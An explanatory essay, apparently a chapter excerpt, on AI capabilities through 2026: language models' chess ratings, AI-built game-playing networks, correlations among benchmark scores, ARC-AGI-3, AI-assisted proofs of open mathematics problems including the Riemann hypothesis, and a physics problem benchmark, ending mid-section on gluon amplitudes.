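A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 percent, and one rated 400 points above should score about 91 percent. Rankings use different scales, so it's safest to compare ratings only within one ranking.

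When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, people had it play the chess engine Stockfish. ChatGPT blundered like a beginner and made illegal moves, according to The Spectator. The ratings below come from chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a website that has since tested more than 100 language models. The words in brackets are settings for how long a model reasons before it answers. A program that picks legal moves at random is rated 400 on this scale.

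| Model | Release | Rating | Games | Legal at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Nov 2022 | −500 | 299 | 47.8% |
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 6 | 204 | 86.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | Sep 2023 | 1643 | 118 | 99.6% |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 1334 | 27 | 99.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (high) | Nov 2025 | 1963 | 51 | 99.7% |
| GPT-5.5 (high) | Apr 2026 | 378 | 38 | 97.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | Sep 2026 | 1996 | 61 | 99.5% |
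| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | Nov 2026 | 2243 | 13 | 99.8% |

Even a small share of illegal moves adds up over a whole game. If errors are independent, a model that makes a legal move on the first attempt 97.2 percent of the time has only about a one-in-three chance of getting through 40 moves without an error.

The exact ratings are not very reliable. The site doesn't name its operator, and Gemini 4 Carbon has played only 13 games, so its rating could be anywhere from about 2040 to 2450. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, rate GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071, while chessbenchllm lists it at 1587 on the same reasoning setting. Both sets of ratings use scales from the chess site Lichess, but for games at different speeds. Google's Gemini models are ahead of OpenAI's in both sets.

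Language models also play chess on Game Arena, a platform that Google DeepMind launched with the data-science site Kaggle in 2025. OpenAI's o3 won its first exhibition tournament, according to Chessdom's *Kaggle AI Chess Exhibition Tournament LIVE*, but Gemini models had taken the lead by early 2026. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules. A model receives the position and the previous moves as text, without a list of legal moves, and loses if it fails four times in a row to produce a legal move. The best Gemini model needed fewer than 0.2 retries a game, while the weakest models needed more than five and often more than ten. Weak models made few illegal moves early in the game, probably because they had memorised standard openings. Later in the game, they often tried moves that left their king in check.

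Kelly (2026) writes in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that language models play by pattern recognition and "intuition", much as people do. That may be true of the strongest models, but others can play the opening well and then miss twenty moves later that the king is in check, which a person who plays the opening well rarely does.

Dedicated chess engines are far stronger than language models even without search, and search makes them stronger still. Novaknown's article *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* reports that Bhaskar's team rated the Leela engine's neural network at 2987 when it played without search. They rated Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best language model they tested, at 2201. With a gap of 786 points, Gemini should score about 1 percent against Leela's network.

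### Why playing strength varied so much

GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct is the oddest entry in the table. It was an older kind of model than GPT-4 and less capable at most things, but its chess rating was more than 1,600 points higher.

The format of the prompt seems to explain much of this. The internet contains many chess games written as lists of moves, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3". GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct is a completion model, which continues whatever text it receives, so it adds a plausible next move when given half of such a list. A chat model receives the list inside a conversation and has to reply to it, which looks much less like a game record. Willison (2024) summarises experiments by the blogger Dynomight, who got GPT-4o, a chat model, to play almost as well as the completion model. One of the two most effective changes was to put three examples of positions and valid moves in the prompt.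 Some chat models evidently had more chess skill than their results suggested.

Playing chess as text also produces some peculiar mistakes. Carlini describes a game in which a colleague castled on the king's side, which players write as O-O. Instead of answering the move, the model added "-O", which made the text read O-O-O, the notation for castling on the queen's side.

The training data matter as much as the prompt. C1-4B, a small language model trained on chess problems rather than whole games, drew 12 and won none of its 1,000 games against Stockfish at a reduced strength (*CHSM8*, 2026). In *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, further training on chess brought another small model close to the level of much larger reasoning models. Companies rarely disclose how many chess games their training data contain, so outsiders cannot tell how much this contributes to the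 difference in chess skill between two leading models.

Longer reasoning has helped some models a lot. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 623 on its medium setting to 1963 on its high setting. But GPT-5.5 stayed below 530 on every setting, which is about as good as choosing legal moves at random. Just over a year before its release, that would have been normal. In an early version of one chess test, Saplin found that no language model won a game against a random player, even though the models could ask for a list of legal moves. By December 2025, *LLM Chess* (2025) reported that only the most powerful reasoning models could beat a random player consistently.

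### Breadth without mastery

GPT-6 Astra has broad abilities by any ordinary standard. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that it scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and 100 percent on a test of exploiting software flaws. The model had also helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, but it plays chess only about as well as a decent club player.

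A machine can master chess without general ability, as Deep Blue did, or have broad ability without mastering chess, as Astra does.

This also counts against the weaker claim that superhuman chess is evidence of general intelligence. In 2026, nearly every program that plays superhuman chess unaided is a dedicated engine, and no leading language model comes close. Someone who learns only that a program plays at that level should therefore think it less likely than before to have broad abilities.

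Language models' chess skill and their general ability may still be related. The best general models of 2026 play much better than those of 2023, and a bad prompt can make a model play below its ability. Developers could perhaps train these models to play far better if they wanted to.

### Building or borrowing the missing skill

A language model that is allowed to run software could play superhuman chess by running Stockfish, much as people multiply large numbers with a calculator. Game Arena doesn't allow its players to use tools, because otherwise the results would mostly measure Stockfish.

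QUEEN, a system built by Bhaskar's team at Princeton, connects Leela's chess network to a small general-purpose language model. The language model learns to read the network's internal activity and to write out a move with reasons for it. QUEEN reached a rating of 2697, close to that of a typical grandmaster. *CHSM8* tested it separately, measured a rating of 2354, and found that between 6 and 11 percent of its answers were missing or illegal.

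Early in training, when QUEEN had a rating of 1782, the researchers replaced Leela with a written description of the board. The rating fell to 514, and the model lost all 32 of its games. Novaknown concludes that the chess skill comes from Leela. That is mostly right, but the rating fell just as far when the researchers kept Leela and did not teach QUEEN to read its output. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much weaker player, graded both models' explanations of chess ideas and rated QUEEN's below its own.

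A broad system can also make a narrow one. In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, a doctoral student at MIT, and his collaborators reported that GPT-6 Astra had made a Go-playing network by choosing the network's parameters itself instead of training them. Hindustan Times compares training to natural selection and Astra's method to genetic engineering.

A simple case shows how anyone could set weights by reasoning. Suppose a network has inputs that equal 1 when a certain point on the board is empty, holds a friendly stone or holds an enemy stone, and 0 otherwise. One unit should detect that a move at point E would capture a lone enemy stone next to it:

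1. Give a weight of 1 to each of five inputs: the enemy stone, the friendly stones on its three other sides, and the emptiness of E.
2. Have the unit add these up, subtract 4, and replace any negative result with 0. It now outputs 1 if all five conditions hold, and 0 if any of them fails.
3. Give a large weight to the connection from this unit to the move at E, so that the network will play there.

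Astra's network had about 1.48 million weights and played Go on a 9-by-9 board, much smaller than the usual 19-by-19. According to the summary in *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026), Astra first produced a network without ever running it, and that network won more than half of its games against two small networks that had learned by playing. Once Astra could watch up to 50 batches of 128 practice games and revise the weights, its network also beat one of the same size that had trained on 20 million games, about 3,000 times as many as Astra saw. However, Astra had already learned a good deal about Go from its training text, and none of these opponents was a strong Go program.

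Kundu repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 5.5. With no practice games, Claude's network won 85 to 94 percent of its games against each of three trained networks, which were much weaker than the ones Astra had faced.

Setting a network's weights by reasoning works better for some tasks than for others. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports that Astra's network for a version of the video game Breakout scored 517, while a network of the same design scored 25 after 500 million steps of training. But in Seaquest, another video game, the trained network scored 89 and Astra's scored 53. Kundu also had Claude write and repair networks for simple control tasks, such as getting an underpowered car up a hill, and found that every successful network used a textbook method. The models seem to be turning strategies that people have already described into weights. Fazl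 Barez, an Oxford researcher quoted by Hindustan Times, thinks Astra could do this only because its training had included earlier experiments by people.

In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026), a language model wrote neural networks for ten games from the rules alone and gave a reason for every weight that others could check. This is one advantage over AlphaZero, whose concepts researchers had to extract from its internal activity.

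When a model plays chess by running Stockfish, the skill comes from Stockfish's programmers. Writing a chess program is better evidence of a model's general ability because, by Chollet's reasoning, the credit for a hand-written program goes to its engineer, in this case Astra. But Astra hasn't built anything superhuman this way.

### Do AI test scores rise together?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and researchers have looked for the same pattern in language models. They usually apply principal component analysis to a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. The first component is the weighted sum of the columns that spreads the models out most widely. The second is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variation.

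The first component's share of the variation indicates how well a single number can summarize all the scores. With ten unrelated tests, each on the same scale, the share would be 10 percent. It would be (1 + 9 × 0.5)/10, or 55 percent, if every pair of tests had a correlation of 0.5, and 100 percent if all the tests ranked and spaced the models identically.

Early studies disagreed about how many underlying factors explain language models' scores. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one 2023 study found three factors and another that year found only one. In 2024, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues reported that a few components captured most of the differences among about 100 models.

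Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has since analyzed a larger set of tests in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written soon after Gemini 3 came out in late 2025. The first component accounts for about half the variation in scores. Every test has a positive weight in it, so a model that ranks high on this component tends to do well on all the tests. The second component was barely distinguishable from chance. Models high on it were good at operating computers and poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Claude.

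Many models had not taken some of the tests, and the analysis filled the gaps with scores from similar models, which could make the results look more orderly than they are. A simpler analysis by Epoch AI compared how pairs of tests rank the models that had taken both. The median correlation was 0.73, and it was almost as high for tests of different kinds (0.68) as for tests of the same kind (0.79).

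Language models' test scores don't establish that the models have a general intelligence like the one psychologists measure in people. Epoch AI describes two explanations that would produce much the same scores. In the first, a single ability lies behind all the tests, so a company that improves it improves performance on all of them. In the second, the abilities are separate, but companies gather training data and pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Epoch AI takes the second component of the scores as slight evidence for separate abilities, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result.

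The models' release dates are another problem. Some of the tests cover models from 2019 to 2025, and a model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at almost everything. Running and spelling scores would also correlate among children aged 5 to 15, because older children are better at both, even if the two skills are unrelated. Epoch AI acknowledges that the range of release dates has a large effect on its correlations.

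Game Arena allows a rough check, because its models are of similar age and its tests are a little unusual. In the results published by Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, ten models played both chess and poker, and their rankings in the two games had a correlation of only 0.16. Gemini 3 Pro was the best at chess but lost money at poker, while GPT-5.2 was fourth at chess and won the most at poker. Claude Opus 4.5 was near the bottom at chess but made a profit at poker. Werewolf, an eight-player game of deception and deduction, had a correlation of 0.62 with chess across eight models. These samples are tiny, but the difference between the two correlations suggests that a single number can be a poor guide to performance on a particular task.

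### Learning unfamiliar games

Correlations between familiar tests can't show whether a model would cope with something new. Chollet's ARC tests are meant to measure this directly. The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the earlier coloured-grid puzzles with small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to work out by experiment what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it.

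ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent, at a cost of about $26,000, when it could carry forward only the notes it wrote. It scored 99.9 percent, for about $19,000, when the test also preserved its hidden reasoning from one step to the next. The second setup is arguably closer to the human test, since people can remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

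To set a human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, paying each $115 for a 90-minute session (about $13 per game attempted) plus $5 per game completed. People can solve every game, though not everyone solves them all. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra* gives the average human tester's score as 48 percent. In the second arrangement, on its highest reasoning setting, Astra completed 96 percent of levels in fewer actions than the median person who completed the same level.

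OpenAI's best score rose from 7.78 percent in July 2026 to 100 percent in November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Models from Google and Anthropic also scored above 97 percent in November. Success on the older puzzles did not guarantee success on the games in ARC-AGI-3. In October, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model, scored 94.5 percent on the first set of puzzles but 5.81 percent on the games. This gap supports the objection that the puzzles partly measure an aptitude for one kind of puzzle.

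These results are the best evidence so far that language models can learn unfamiliar tasks efficiently, which is close to what Chollet means by intelligence. But the count of actions leaves out what the model learned in earlier training, as was also true of the examples counted in GPT-3's few-shot learning. ARC Prize doesn't call Astra a general intelligence, because every game has fixed rules and a definite goal.

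A model can learn new games faster than most people and still play chess like a club player because the two tests measure different skills. The difficulty in an ARC game is mostly in working out the rules. Chess rules are easy to learn by comparison with playing well, and a high rating requires beating opponents who have spent years on the game.

In its notes, Astra wrote the mechanics of each game as compact logical rules, in its own shorthand, and used them to plan. In another set-up, where it could run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, extended it when guards appeared, and checked its predictions against what happened next. In a small way this is what a theory does, and the planetary-orbit transformer produced nothing like it. But the games are much easier to figure out than nature, because their designers made sure that a short set of rules exists and a player can test a guess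 with the next move.

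## Open problems in mathematics solved by AI

The methods of game-playing programs suit mathematics better than most other research, because a program can check every step of a proof. In 2024 a program based on AlphaZero did well in a contest for school students, and by the end of 2026 AI systems had settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

### From contests to open problems

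The International Mathematical Olympiad sets school students six hard problems. In July 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of them, and a companion program for geometry solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score, one point short of gold. AlphaProof searches for the next step of a proof much as AlphaZero searches for a move, and the proof checker Lean verifies that each step is valid. DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems into Lean's language, and AlphaProof learned by trying to prove or disprove them.

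A year later, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard, as IBM's *The mathematicians teaching AI to reason* recounts. They worked in ordinary language, without Lean. The timeline on Lean's website lists another gold for Aristotle, a specialised system from the company Harmonic that writes its proofs in Lean.

Contest problems have known solutions, so they can't show whether a system would find something new. The next tests came from a website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős. The AI system Aristotle proved a version of problem 124 in late 2025, but Bloom thought the proof was short and fairly easy, according to 科學人's *AI首次獨立破解30年數學懸案！人類數學家最終堡壘已被攻克？* (2025).

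Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that two enthusiasts announced on Christmas morning that GPT-5.2 had solved Erdős problem 333, but a few hours later another user found that Erdős had settled it himself in 1977. By 4 January the two enthusiasts had a solution to problem 728 that nobody could find in the literature. In May a Google DeepMind team reported that its agent had solved 9 of 353 open problems.

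### How a language model and Lean work together

Lean is a programming language in which people and programs write mathematical statements and proofs. Suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. They first have to define "even", for instance by saying that a number is even if it equals some whole number added to itself. If the two even numbers are a = r + r and b = s + s, the proof has to supply a number that gives a + b when added to itself. The number r + s works, and Lean confirms this from the rules of arithmetic. If the proof supplied r × s instead, Lean would reject it.

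A language model can use Lean as follows:

1. A person or a model writes the statement to prove in Lean.
2. The model sketches an argument and breaks it into smaller claims.
3. The model writes a proof of each claim, and Lean reports any step that does not follow.
4. The model repairs the step or tries another approach until no gaps remain.

The model can guess because Lean will reject a wrong guess. Lean's kernel, which does the checking, is a small program that applies logical axioms literally. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

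Lean cannot tell whether a formal statement means what its author intended, so people still have to check that. A formal proof may also take earlier results on trust. For example, *Beyond the Library* describes an AI-written Lean version of the disproof of one Erdős conjecture, which runs to 14,831 lines and assumes two older theorems. (*Beyond the Library* (2026) adds that its researchers compared both with the original sources by hand.)

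### The idea that refuted Erdős's unit-distance conjecture

OpenAI announced that disproof on 20 May 2026. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with a spacing of 1 gives about 2n such pairs, since most points have four neighbours and each pair contains two points.

Erdős found that a longer distance gives more pairs. In a large grid of n whole-number points, every point away from the edge has 12 others at a distance of 5, because 25 = 0² + 5² = 3² + 4². This gives about 6n pairs, and shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns their distance into 1. A distance of √65 gives each of these points 16 partners, and √1105 gives 32.

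The number of partners depends on the prime factors of the squared distance, as with 65 = 5 × 13 and 1,105 = 5 × 13 × 17. Each new prime factor that is one more than a multiple of 4 doubles the number of partners. But it also multiplies the squared distance by that prime, so the grid needs about that many times more points to fit such distances. Because the primes keep getting bigger, each doubling requires a larger increase in the number of points than the last. The number of pairs therefore grows only slightly faster than n, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

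OpenAI's model found one that does by changing the number system. A grid point (a, b) corresponds to the complex number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Among these numbers, 5 is no longer prime, because it equals (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing 2 + i by 2 − i gives (3 + 4i)/5, which lies exactly one unit from zero. Choosing between the two factors of primes like 5 produces the partners.

In a richer number system, a single prime can split into many pairs of factors. The prime 101 splits into f pairs in certain systems of degree 2f, where the degree is the number of ordinary fractions needed to specify one number. Each pair gives a separate choice, so the number of partners grows exponentially with f. The new proof keeps the primes fixed and moves to ever richer number systems, whereas Erdős added primes within one system.

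An invented example shows why this helps. Suppose each step to a richer system multiplies the number of points by 1,000 and the number of partners per point by 2. After f steps there are n = 1000^f points with 2^f partners each. Since 2 is about 1000^0.1, each point has about n^0.1 partners, and the number of pairs grows like n^1.1. Doubling the partners per point always takes 1,000 times as many points, whereas in the grid that factor kept rising.

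This would fail if the numbers became too widely spaced as the degree rose, as they usually do. But number theorists had known since the 1960s of infinite sequences of number systems, called class field towers, in which a standard measure of the spacing stays bounded. The model used such a tower and then treated each number as a point in the plane.

Nine mathematicians simplified the proof and commented on it in Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. Their version showed that the number of pairs can grow at least as fast as n^(1 + 6×10⁻³⁸). Will Sawin, one of the nine, soon raised the exponent to 1.014, which means about 1 percent more pairs per point each time the number of points doubles.

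### How new was the idea?

Sendhil Mullainathan, an MIT computer scientist who also worked on the planetary-orbit study, considers the disproof a real conceptual advance. He argues that the model went beyond simple brute force and introduced some small new abstractions. But the disproof combined ideas already in the mathematical literature, and he does not consider it a leap like Einstein's, according to 张 (2026) in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*.

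The commentary by Alon and colleagues supports both parts of this view. Mathematicians had already used class field towers to construct error-correcting codes and dense packings of spheres, and the method for producing many numbers of size 1 resembles earlier work in number theory. The new step was to let the degree grow without limit in a problem about the plane. Sawin explains that this step was hard to see because taking larger and larger pieces of any single richer number system gives Erdős's old bound again, and nothing in that calculation suggests trying a sequence of systems. Another of the nine, Jacob Tsimerman, had looked for a counterexample and thought of raising the degree, but found it too daunting.

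Tim Gowers, also one of the nine, proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of yes-or-no hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. Someone without the hints could try every possible series, which would take about a thousand attempts for ten hints and about a trillion for 40. He guesses that the unit-distance disproof needs few hints, starting with "look for a counterexample", and that the best human work on a related Erdős problem would need many more. On this account, the model's advantage was being able to draw on a great deal of mathematics and spend effort on unlikely ideas.

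Melanie Matchett Wood thinks a group of suitable experts would also have found the counterexample if they had spent the same time looking. That's a fair point, but nobody had assembled such a group in 80 years. She also fairly warns that the public doesn't see the cases where AI claims a proof and is wrong. Bill Gasarch adds in Computational Complexity's *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (2026) that the line between combining known ideas and having new ones is very thin, for people as well as machines.

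### Results in computer science

3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and many results in computer science depended on the assumption that no method could lower the exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered it to 1.9992. The paper also lowered the exponent for all-pairs shortest paths, the problem of finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, from 3 to 2.9995. The 3SUM improvement refutes the assumption, although for a billion numbers it would save less than 2 percent of the steps, all else being equal.

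Anthropic's model Claude discovered the algorithm. It adapts a 1982 method for multiplying long, thin matrices, leaving out the operations that affect only unwanted entries of the answer. The two authors had tried similar plans with other methods and failed. They simplified and strengthened Claude's algorithm and worked out further consequences. The result applies to so many problems because researchers had spent decades building reductions, which are methods for turning one problem into another. They had mostly used reductions to argue that if one problem was hard, so were the others, but the same reductions now extend the improvement to those other problems.

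OpenAI's matrix multiplication result is more fundamental. In October 2026, the company published a method that multiplies two n-by-n matrices in about n^2.25 steps. The best earlier exponent was about 2.37. On 24 November, it published a proof that no method can have an exponent below 9/4 (2.25). AlphaTensor had found faster methods for particular matrix sizes, but the new proof applies to all possible methods, including those not yet discovered.

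Kasanmascheff explains in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the proof works by contradiction. It begins with networks that check lists for repeated items. If the exponent were below 9/4, many such networks could be compressed into one that is smaller than a proven minimum.

That minimum was itself a major discovery. The proof shows that the number of logic gates a circuit needs to check a list for repeats grows faster than the list. Researchers had sought a bound of this kind for general circuits since the early 1970s. OpenAI did not announce this bound, and two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed it in the text. Zamir thinks it may matter more than the matrix result, according to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026).

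These were part of a much larger output. Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”* (2026) reports that on 6 October OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts with solutions to hundreds of open problems, and later retracted some because of mistakes. On 26 October it announced proofs of the Kakeya and Stein restriction conjectures, two famous problems in geometry and the study of waves, in all dimensions. It had also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that certain logic puzzles take exponentially long to solve, and produced an existence proof in quantum field theory. This time it asked outside experts to organise groups to explain the results and, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, to credit the earlier work behind them.

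### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns a function closely connected to the prime numbers. It states that all the function's zeros, apart from a simple known set, lie on one line, which limits how far the number of primes can stray from a smooth estimate. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof on 20 November 2026 after about six weeks of work with Claude.

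The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. The next day, members of the Lean community confirmed that it was correct. They checked that the files proved the original hypothesis and assumed nothing unproven, and they ran several independent checking programs (*An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, 2026). People had written the formal statement of the hypothesis for Lean's shared library before the proof existed (*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, 2025).

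*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, includes Alpöge's account of how he and Claude divided the work. By his account, he chose the approach, which combined two ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting, and steered Claude to a similar situation for the real problem. Claude then supplied dozens of steps that astonished him.

One of these steps extends an argument that Sergei Stepanov used on a related problem about polynomials. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeated zeros separately, so if it has an m-fold zero at each of N points, m × N can't exceed d. For example, a polynomial of degree 1,000 can have zeros at up to 1,000 points, but tenfold zeros at no more than 100. Mathematicians find repeated zeros by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to do this with whole numbers. Claude proposed imitating the repetition with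 a long chain of theta lifts, a known operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another. For primes up to X, it suggested a chain of length √X.

### Specialised systems and general models

| Result | Date | System | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad silver | July 2024 | AlphaProof (specialised) | Translated the problems into Lean |
| Olympiad gold | July 2025 | Language models (general); Aristotle (specialised) | Set the problems |
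| Erdős problem 728 | January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro (general), with Aristotle as checker | Chose the problem and the prompts |
| Unit distances | May 2026 | OpenAI model (general) | Chose the problem, checked and simplified the proof |
| 3SUM and shortest paths | October 2026 | Claude (general) | Simplified, strengthened and extended the algorithm |
| Riemann hypothesis | November 2026 | Claude (general) | Chose the approach and guided the early work |

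Specialised systems were ahead in 2024, but general models produced most of the big results of 2026. OpenAI (2026) describes the model behind the unit-distance disproof as general-purpose and not trained specifically for mathematics. Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică* reports that a later study found GPT-5.5 Pro could reproduce the result on its own in eight attempts. The standard version of GPT-5.5 is very bad at chess, so general models evidently did not have to become good at chess before they could solve such problems.

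However, a method from the games did carry over to mathematics. Companies train reasoning models partly by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, much as AlphaZero learned from the results of its games. 虎嗅网's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026) argues that AI succeeded early in mathematics because answers can be checked immediately, impartially and without fatigue. This supports the weaker version of the method claim, that trial and error with an automatic checker is one of the parts needed. Broad knowledge was also needed. The unit-distance disproof used tools from number theory to answer a question about geometry, and a system that had learned only geometry could not have found it.

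### Solving problems and building theories

Besides solving problems, mathematicians pose conjectures, make definitions and build theories. Like a scientific theory, a mathematical theory explains many separate facts by showing that they hold for the same reason, though it doesn't have to fit observations. Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether a conjecture is interesting or a definition useful. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, argued in an October 2026 lecture that solving problems is only a means to broader ends, according to *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* in The Indian Express.

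Machines have produced conjectures for decades. Lenat's program AM arrived at Goldbach's in the 1970s. Choosing the conjectures worth years of work is harder, and there is little evidence that AI can do it. People posed all the famous problems that AI solved in 2026. Daniel Litt, another of the nine commentators, observes that the best autonomous results came from working through entire lists of problems, whereas a mathematician picks a few questions out of curiosity.

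There are some signs of more initiative. Anthropic says that in August, Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but found a different new result in the attempt and offered to write it up as a paper. The overlooked theorem about circuits is evidence against this, because outsiders had to recognize its importance. The mathematician writing in Nautilus doubts that current models would have asked the question behind compressed sensing, which lets MRI machines build an image from far fewer measurements. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody has tested it.

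There is also little evidence of AI creating new definitions. Alon and colleagues identify two lemmas as the main novelty of the unit-distance disproof, and both use existing definitions. Bloom says the disproof doesn't give geometers the kind of powerful new tools they would have expected from a proof of the conjecture. But he and three others soon used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of numbers, so the idea was useful beyond the original problem.

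The proof of the Riemann hypothesis may still turn out to contain a new theory. Tao had said in March that such a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports mathematicians' views on which of the two the proof contains. Jonathan Keating of Oxford said that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, used many ideas that people had already toyed with. At first glance, the full proof seemed to him to have "completely different ingredients". His colleague James Maynard thought it was too early to say how much of the full proof was a theory-building breakthrough. Alpöge himself does not yet understand all of it.

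Lean requires a proof to state every definition it uses, so researchers can search the 17 million lines for definitions that are missing from earlier mathematics and that many separate parts of the argument depend on. If they find any, they will still have to see whether those definitions help with other problems. Gowers guessed in May that AI would soon reach a high level at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions. He had also predicted that AI would soon solve problems nobody could dismiss as easier than expected, and it did so six months later.

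## Theoretical physics in 2026: calculations and proposed theories

In 2026, systems that can prove the Riemann hypothesis also did well at calculations in theoretical physics, as one might expect given how much mathematics physicists use. But a physicist also has to decide what to calculate, and a theory can be free of mathematical mistakes and still be wrong about nature.

### Fifty unpublished problems

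Suvrat Raju, a physicist at the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru, once gave a leading AI model a problem he had solved but never published. The model got it wrong but did better than he expected, according to unwire.hk's *GPT-6 Astra 做未公開物理題 50 題答對 49 題兼挑出人手答案錯處* (2026). He and a colleague then asked other physicists for the hardest unpublished problems they could devise. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) presents the resulting 50 problems.

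A world expert in the right specialty could solve a typical problem within about a day without AI. Some problems came from physicists' private notes. More often, a contributor changed something in a calculation from a recent paper, so that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. One problem is to find when a certain kind of black hole in four dimensions starts to give back the information that fell into it. Raju, who had co-written a published paper solving the five-dimensional version, needed about a day to redo the calculation in four.

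A program had to be able to check every answer. A formula can be written in many equivalent ways, so the researchers usually gave values for the quantities in it and asked for the resulting number. Each AI agent worked from a single prompt without hints and could write and run code. It attempted the whole set once with web search and once without.

| Agent | Correct with web search | Correct without |
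|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Astra's run with web search cost $116, or $2.33 a problem. With only one run of each kind, a difference of three problems could be due to chance.

The researchers had initially scored Astra at close to 90 percent. To find out where it had gone wrong, they gave it the human solutions to compare with its own, and Astra found subtle mistakes in the human ones. The experts corrected their solutions, and each corrected answer agreed with Astra's. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, who wrote one of the faulty solutions, now has Astra check one of his old papers every day and says it has comments on almost all of them. Rechecking only the disagreements can raise a score but never lower it, though this matters little here because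 a wrong answer could be counted as correct only if Astra and the contributor both reached the same wrong number.

Astra failed only one problem, which was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. The contributor had started from an equation, and finding that equation requires a rather loose reading of the question. No other agent solved the problem either.

Many of the problems rely on formulas from research papers, yet Astra lost only three correct answers when it couldn't look anything up. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the leading models have memorised much of the physics literature. The answers were not public, but a few may have leaked because some contributors had used AI tools while solving their problems.

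Older physics tests had made the models look much weaker. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found that this was mostly because of faults in the tests. Physicists, mainly at Yale, checked six of the tests using GPT-5.6 Sol's answers and traced 308 errors. Of these, 194 came from flawed questions or reference solutions, 95 from the marking and only 19 from the model. One marking program gave Sol no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference solution was √6P/18, which is the same number. In one of its real mistakes, Sol correctly calculated three quantities as 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the numbers themselves.

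After the corrections, Sol's score rose from 47 to 79 percent on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. The two scores are not exactly comparable because the physicists had to drop 86 of the 202 questions.

Ansari and colleagues also gave several open problems in theoretical physics to agents of the kind that had succeeded on open problems in mathematics. The agents made much less progress on the physics problems and did not fully solve any. AI systems can evidently score almost perfectly on well-posed calculations and still fail on open questions.

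### A formula for gluons

A language model contributed to a new result in particle physics in February 2026. The result concerns gluons, the particles that carry the strong force, which holds protons and neutrons together. To predict how particles will scatter off one another, physicists calculate a quantity called an amplitude. Each gluon has one of two spin orientations, plus or minus. According to a textbook argument, the amplitude is zero in the simplest approximation if more than three gluons take part and exactly one of them is minus.

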